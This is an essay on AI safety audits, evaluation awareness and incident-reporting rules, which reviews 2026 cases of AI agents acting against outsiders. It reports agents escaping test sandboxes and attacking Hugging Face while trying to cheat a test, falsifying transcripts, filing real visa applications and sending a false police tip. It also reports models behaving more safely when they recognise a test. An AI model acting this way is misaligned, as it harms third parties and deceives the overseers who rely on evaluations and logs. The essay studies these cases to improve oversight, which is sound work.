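An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the developer had followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and that the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.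 Their cost figures are loose estimates, and several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing more of it.

### What developers stand to lose

The fee matters little to a company that spends billions on computers, but a delay can be expensive. If a new model would add $5 million a day to a developer's sales, a 30-day review before release could cost it up to $150 million and a 90-day review up to $450 million, although some customers would buy later. In May 2026 a draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the president put off signing it after the industry objected, and that the final order allowed 30 days.

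Developers also worry that an auditor who works for several of them could carry secrets from one to another. Companies considering a merger handle this problem with "clean teams", who see the other company's confidential records but take no part in decisions where they could use that information. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model on the answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to do this. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems.

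A written finding that a safeguard was weak could also become evidence in court. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a hacking incident, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But an audit could help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care. The legal risk from an audit is greatest for a company that learns of a problem and does nothing.

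Finally, developers want to control what the public hears. Most evaluations take place under confidential contracts that let developers influence what evaluators may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Evaluators need the developer's permission to test the next model, so they have a reason to soften a harsh report.

### Early tests and promises

In early 2023 OpenAI let a small research group, which later became the nonprofit METR, test GPT-4 before its release. The group tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. The testers did not have the final version and could not train the model further, so their result was weak evidence of what a determined user might get the model to do.

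In July 2023, seven American companies voluntarily promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the testing of their models before release. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. That year Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that has since studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The United States founded a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models.

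Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. METR has examined companies' records in more depth. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and for another assessment it read the unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In 2026 it investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

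Such access was rare. As of January 2026 most evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Developers sometimes changed the model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. METR had at most about 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had about 20. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had used outside evaluators less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release.

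### The White House accord

President Trump canceled his predecessor's rules on AI safety testing in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday (2026)). The government kept its testing framework confidential. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

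That summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments. On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

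- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- a committee of independent directors who receive reports from all of these people.

Public companies have long used a similar arrangement for their accounts. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, so these layers do not guarantee much by themselves.

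Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was only a start. On December 3 the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met officials and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors could check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

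The signatories also did not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the definitions are indeed missing. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly firm to examine a narrow set of controls, which would be surface adoption. In 1933, by contrast, the New York Stock Exchange could refuse to list a company that did not submit audited accounts.

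### What customers can demand

The purchaser requirement worked for control charts because the army bought weapons in huge quantities, could test them itself and would suffer if they failed. The American government is also an important buyer of AI. In May 2026 the military announced agreements with eight leading companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as defense and health. This would probably persuade companies that want those contracts to accept audits. But some developers do not sell to governments, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, does not prioritize selling products. Governments also have no equivalent of the army's sampling tables, which specified the exact quality a manufacturer had to meet.

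Many business customers already refuse to buy online software until an outside accountant has examined the seller's security controls and issued a SOC 2 report. Desai writes that the American accountants' association and AIUC, an AI insurance and standards company, now offer this examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Customers are most likely to insist on audits for harms they would suffer themselves. A bank will want proof that an AI agent does not leak its customers' records. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to a stranger planning a biological attack. The army did not have this problem, because its own soldiers used the fuses.

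Insurers and investors could fill part of this gap, since they may lose money when a model harms a third party, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Investors look more promising, because before 1933 the companies that hired auditors voluntarily tended to be those that needed new shareholders, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What laws can require

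When Congress required audits in 1934, about 80 percent of public companies already had them. The country had a large accounting profession, and the SEC could take offenders to court. In AI, authorities can take offenders to court in some places, but the other two conditions are not met.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois passed the first state law requiring large AI developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans but not to have them audited. The 2028 start date gives evaluators time to hire and train people, which a four-week deadline does not.

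European regulators have more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide sales, The Next Web reported. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in sales would be €600 million, hundreds of times the price of an AAL-2 audit. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which commits them to independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta had not signed as of January 2026.

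Deciding what an auditor should check is harder. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but set few standards for its contents. In 1919, a hospital with twice the usual death rate could meet the American College of Surgeons' standard. Similarly, a developer that follows a weak policy could pass an audit more easily than one that sometimes breaks a strict policy. A law can help produce a measurement method that does not yet exist, as one did for surgical death rates at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but that took nine years, and AI models change within months.

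American federal law is less settled. A June 2026 House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included a part on independent verification. By early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major bills on frontier AI, one of which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had passed, and Trump had said in September that developers should police themselves.

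In November Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law providing for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion has some basis, since trade associations once promoted uniform cost accounting partly to stop competitors from cutting prices, and a $1 million audit would burden a start-up far more than Anthropic.

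But an industry can also want regulation because customers will not trust it otherwise. Aviation leaders campaigned for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential without it. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to exempt small developers with weaker models and to keep the leading companies from writing the standards, but it would be a poor reason to leave those companies unexamined.

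### Proof and competition

A/B testing spread at Microsoft because each test gave a manager a result to use the following week. An evaluator who finds a flaw that engineers can fix before launch gives them a similarly useful result. In 2025, for example, the US institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, which suggests their engineers found outside criticism useful.

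Demonstrating the value of an evaluation is less persuasive when the remedy is to postpone the launch, or when the evaluators find no problems. A demonstration at one company also seldom influences others. Few useful practices spread between rival Indian mills. AI developers usually keep evaluators' findings confidential, so their rivals cannot see how useful an evaluation was.

Competition spread quality control because drivers could tell that Japanese cars broke down less often. Users can't easily tell whether a model would help a terrorist, and a developer that skips an evaluation may reach the market first. Competition is therefore more likely to discourage evaluations than to spread them, unless all the competitors accept them at once.

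The nuclear industry managed this because an accident at one plant could ruin every company. AI developers may have come to see their own situation the same way after the incidents of 2026, and a joint pledge means that no signatory is put at a disadvantage to the other five. But Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The nuclear companies also had a regulator that could shut down a plant when private criticism failed, and the accord has no comparable backing.

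### Who evaluates, and who is protected

The companies that signed the accord will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, which would create the same conflict of interest as at Enron. Independence is also harder to achieve in AI because many people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, and because there are very few clients. Financial auditing rules treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories, for equal fees, would get 17 percent from each.

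Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, a regulator or a levy on the industry, but find too little evidence to recommend one. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Evaluators have also started to write their own rules. Eight organizations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, an evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and may not accept payment that depends on the findings.

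Independent researchers face a different risk. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so someone who does this to expose a weakness can lose an account or be sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith. Many software companies already make similar promises to security researchers. The proposed safe harbor resembles the immunity that the FAA gave pilots, but it protects the person who finds a mistake rather than the person who made it.

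Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbor only for people who follow set practices, because a broad one could leave nobody liable for harm. An accident at the British institute supports their caution. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and by October 1 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

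### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, unlike a steel rod, which is the same whether or not an inspector picks it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how this can mislead evaluators. A model may do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, or act more safely during a test than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose a model cheats on 30 percent of tasks in ordinary use but only 5 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 17.5 percent. If a later version recognizes 95 percent of the tests, they will measure about 6 percent. The developer could announce a large improvement even though the model still cheats on 30 percent of customers' tasks.

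AI models may already behave better when they are told they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered the previous model's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

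The British institute has more experience, and its findings support the same conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. When AISI tested an early version of a new Anthropic model, the model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. This may not change a model's behavior, but evaluators can no longer assume that it won't. Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models improve at hiding it. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a model from Anthropic's Mythos line has already shown evaluation awareness with no trace in its written reasoning.

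Car regulators once faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers then measured the exhaust on the road and found far more pollution. An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, and comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use should help evaluators detect this. Only the developer holds the records of ordinary use, so evaluators would need access that few of them have had.

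## AI incident reporting, 2024 to December 2026

Outside evaluators usually have access to a model for only a few weeks, so governments also want to hear what goes wrong at other times. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. Information sharing is a less formal, continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

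A developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits, fines and embarrassment, and it usually holds most of the evidence. Between July and October 2026, several companies admitted that their AI agents had acted against outsiders. These admissions are the first real test of how developers behave in this position.

### Incidents and near misses

In May 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property. The EU's AI Act, adopted that year, lists similar harms. A definition based on harm excludes cases in which a model escapes its restrictions but hurts nobody.

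In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a control incident as AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if it causes no harm and affects no one outside. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

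Suppose a company lets an agent read one folder. If the agent finds a password and uses it to open another company's files, or opens a forbidden folder inside its own company, that is a control incident. If a monitor stops the agent just before it uses the password, that is a near miss. If the agent was following instructions planted by a hacker, the agencies would not treat the event mainly as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent.

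The definition could help with a problem hospitals had, where staff did not report most harm because they did not think it was the kind of event to report. The word "significant" still leaves room for judgment, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Their guidance is also voluntary.

### Who found out, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits. About 700 of them, trying to cheat on the test, joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where people share AI models and data.

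Hugging Face's own staff detected and contained the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security team received an alert about its own systems on July 19 and connected the two events the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage on July 5 did not understand this, so they repaired the system and testing resumed. The warning did not reach other people within OpenAI, much as United's 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach other airlines.

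| Case | Who revealed it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI admitted its part about ten days after the main intrusion |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI | It told the government a month after discovering the breach |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | Google, after a newspaper asked | The public heard after nearly two months |
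| US visa applications (Anthropic) | Anthropic | The model filed them in May and August, and the public heard in October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Anthropic | The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Gemini entered the three companies' systems while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

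*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In the case of the false tip, Philadelphia police criticized a delay of roughly two months.

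The delays had different causes. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and waited, so a deadline would have helped. Anthropic did not know about the false tip until September, and then told the police within a couple of weeks. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline even though the police heard more than two months after the tip arrived. A developer that seldom examines its records will discover few incidents, so these deadlines will seldom apply to it.

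These are only the cases that became public. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR proposed that developers record all such incidents and let outside investigators examine the most serious ones.

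### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave METR a chance to try this when it invited two of METR's staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to see more data. They received more than 1,000 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

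Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI let them examine only events between June 26 and July 13. This excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, although they wrote that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

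The investigators also admitted that wanting other developers to invite outsiders in the future had affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

The report therefore provided much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission could find out what the reactor's supplier had known about the faulty valve and when, but METR had agreed not to ask the equivalent question about OpenAI.

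*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the reports that METR and OpenAI published on the same day in August, and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The two reports might not have been published if the breach had not become public.

### Why the breach was not reportable

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report AI incidents, so reporting duties come mainly from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

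The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

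Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause came closest to applying, since some agents had altered records of their own actions, but it would have applied only if OpenAI had also concluded that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

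| Rules | Deadline | Covers the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, since the definition is nearly the same |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, as a control incident |
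| Draft rules of the SAFE exchange | Four business days | Yes, if the developer is a member |

Under the federal definition, OpenAI arguably had a control incident in late May, when agents that were supposed to be offline reached the internet. If California had used that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by mid-June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face, or by about the start of June under a 72-hour deadline. It is unclear whether the state would have done anything useful with the report, but writing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to ask what the agents were doing.

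The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois do little to fix this, because they apply only to events a developer must report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Two other states have already adopted the definition.

California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of leading developers as well as incident reports. Members of Congress had called the dangers it addressed hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, though he has an interest in saying so.

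OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after admitting the breach (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Whatever other motives OpenAI had, the request makes commercial sense, because a company that has had to admit an embarrassing incident benefits if a stricter law obliges its rivals to admit theirs.

### What the EU did

OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reuters reported in December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. The earlier inquiries therefore seem to have been preliminary.

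It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Act's list of serious incidents covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count too. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes internal tests from the law entirely. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, about three weeks after the main intrusion.

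Even a clear duty to report would not have produced an investigation like METR's. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU does not require developers to let outsiders investigate, or to share what they learn with other developers.

### Proposals for a better system

The AI industry has begun to design its own system. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft as a request for comments on how organizations could learn confidentially from AI security incidents.

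Under the draft, a member would have to report when its AI system enters a third party's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after the operator suspects that this is unauthorized. Members would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- notify the affected organizations as soon as possible;
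- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish the preliminary facts within 30 days, when appropriate;
- describe progress on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The drafters decided that intent does not matter, so a member would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. Without that rule, several of the 2026 cases might have been exempt from reporting.

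The draft has no safe harbor, so a member's confidential report could help someone sue that member, and a private exchange cannot stop a prosecutor from demanding the report. Developers can also decline to join. Airlines could also choose whether to start their own reporting programs, but the FAA's consent gave their pilots something in return.

GovAI's brief is addressed to lawmakers and recommends that they:

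1. require developers to report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what;
5. specify which records developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbor arrangements to encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and see that the whole industry learns the lessons.

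The second recommendation would have the most immediate effect, because most of the 2026 cases happened during tests. The seventh resembles the follow-up inspections by INPO, the nuclear industry's institute.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices in designing any such system: its goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. These choices depend on one another. A regulator that wants to punish violations needs names and compulsory reports, while an agency that wants to learn from mistakes may learn more from voluntary reports by people who trust it. SB 53 makes reporting compulsory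 but sets the threshold so high that the state may learn very little from the reports.

### Finding another NASA

American pilots accepted the reporting system once their reports went to NASA, which could not punish them, instead of the FAA. AI developers have no equally neutral body to report to. The EU's AI Office receives their reports and is part of the European Commission, which can fine them, much as the FAA in 1975 both received pilots' reports and could punish them. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general enforces the law. *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them the way Newsday obtained surgeons' death rates.

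NIST is the American agency most like NASA, since it sets standards and does not punish companies. The October guidance includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. However, the White House's AI task force has also said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process. Several developers sell to the military, so they may hesitate to report their worst incidents to an official of an important customer.

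AI incident reports would also be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. If NASA publishes a report that a crew misread a chart near a busy airport, the crew could have worked for any of a dozen airlines. If NIST published a report that an unreleased model had escaped a hacking test and attacked a website that hosts AI data, readers could narrow the source to a handful of companies. Omitting the type of model and test would protect the company better, but other developers need those details to avoid the same mistake.

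INPO avoided this problem by naming companies to one another but not to the public. AI developers could do the same, but then Australians and Philadelphians would depend on a system whose findings they could not read. Whether or not reports were public, they could leave out individual engineers' names.

### Immunity for companies

A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach in August. In November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

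Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Bonta had issued a subpoena to OpenAI. The state could therefore have pursued OpenAI even if the company had published nothing. Other developers may still conclude that candor would hurt them.

The difference matters most for near misses that nobody outside the developer has noticed. Suppose reporting one would cost the developer $10 million in legal trouble and bad publicity, or $50 million if outsiders exposed it first. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, silence has an expected cost of $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not report. It would report if a safe harbor reduced the cost of reporting to $2 million, or if the chance of exposure rose to 30 percent, which would raise the expected cost of silence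 to $15 million.

The safe harbor reduces the developer's incentive to spend on safety by lowering the cost of each near miss from $5 million to $2 million, while better detection increases that incentive by raising the cost to $10 million. The safe harbor's effect on safety spending is the strongest economic argument against immunity for companies, and it is most persuasive where detection is weak.

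A safe harbor for developers that report incidents has other problems. Developers already have little liability. Fischer and Presta explain that the federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. A broad safe harbor would also protect a company that saw warning signs and kept going. Calvin says that despite red flags, OpenAI "continued business as usual". And victims such as Hugging Face never agreed to give up their claims in exchange for better reports.

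Aviation's waiver is much narrower than immunity for a company. It protects only the person who files, and it has never protected an airline from passengers' lawsuits. A comparable rule for AI might bar a regulator from using a promptly filed report of a near miss as evidence, but still let it act on evidence from elsewhere and let victims sue. Such a rule could preserve most of the learning that reports make possible. It might not satisfy a company's lawyers, though, because private plaintiffs could still try to get the report.

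### No radar

Pilots who stray from their altitude have a reason to report it, because they know a controller may have seen it on radar and airliners carry flight recorders. AI developers face no equivalent monitoring. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and the developers themselves.

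Victims are an unreliable source of incident reports. Hugging Face, a technology company with a security team, caught its intruders, but Philadelphia police received what looked like an ordinary tip and did not learn its origin until Anthropic told them. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but someone who does not know that an AI agent was involved has no reason to do so. More reliable attribution, GovAI's fourth recommendation, would help victims identify the developer.

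A developer's own logs are in some ways more informative than a flight recorder, because they can include an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. But only the developer can read them, and OpenAI has too many for people to read them all. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, whereas pilots cannot alter a flight recorder's data while flying. Regulators may therefore need rules about how developers protect these logs as well as how long they keep them.

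### Employees as reporters

Much of what NASA learned came from individuals, and individuals at AI companies could report too. Leading developers employ thousands of people, so it is easier to hide who wrote a report than which company it concerns. An engineer who reports that an agent broke out of a test also admits less fault than a pilot who reports flying too low. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, which suggests that many will speak up about risk, at least in a group.

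SB 53 gives employees who report incidents some protection. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes its requirements for whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation. The state also keeps employees' reports out of public records. But SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to handle critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something odd in a log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report suspected violations. If the event falls below SB 53's threshold, there may be no violation to report.

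Employees have reasons to keep quiet even when the law protects them. Many own shares in their company, which could lose value after a scandal, and a whistleblower may have trouble finding work at the few other firms that build similar models. Aviation's protections would have to be adapted, because pilots can save their licenses by filing reports and engineers have no license to save. Engineers would need a guarantee against dismissal and against lawsuits over confidentiality agreements, for reports of near misses as well as violations.

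Such a channel might have helped in May, when an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet. Anthropic could not have used it to warn the Philadelphia police about the false tip in July, because the company did not detect the tip until late September.
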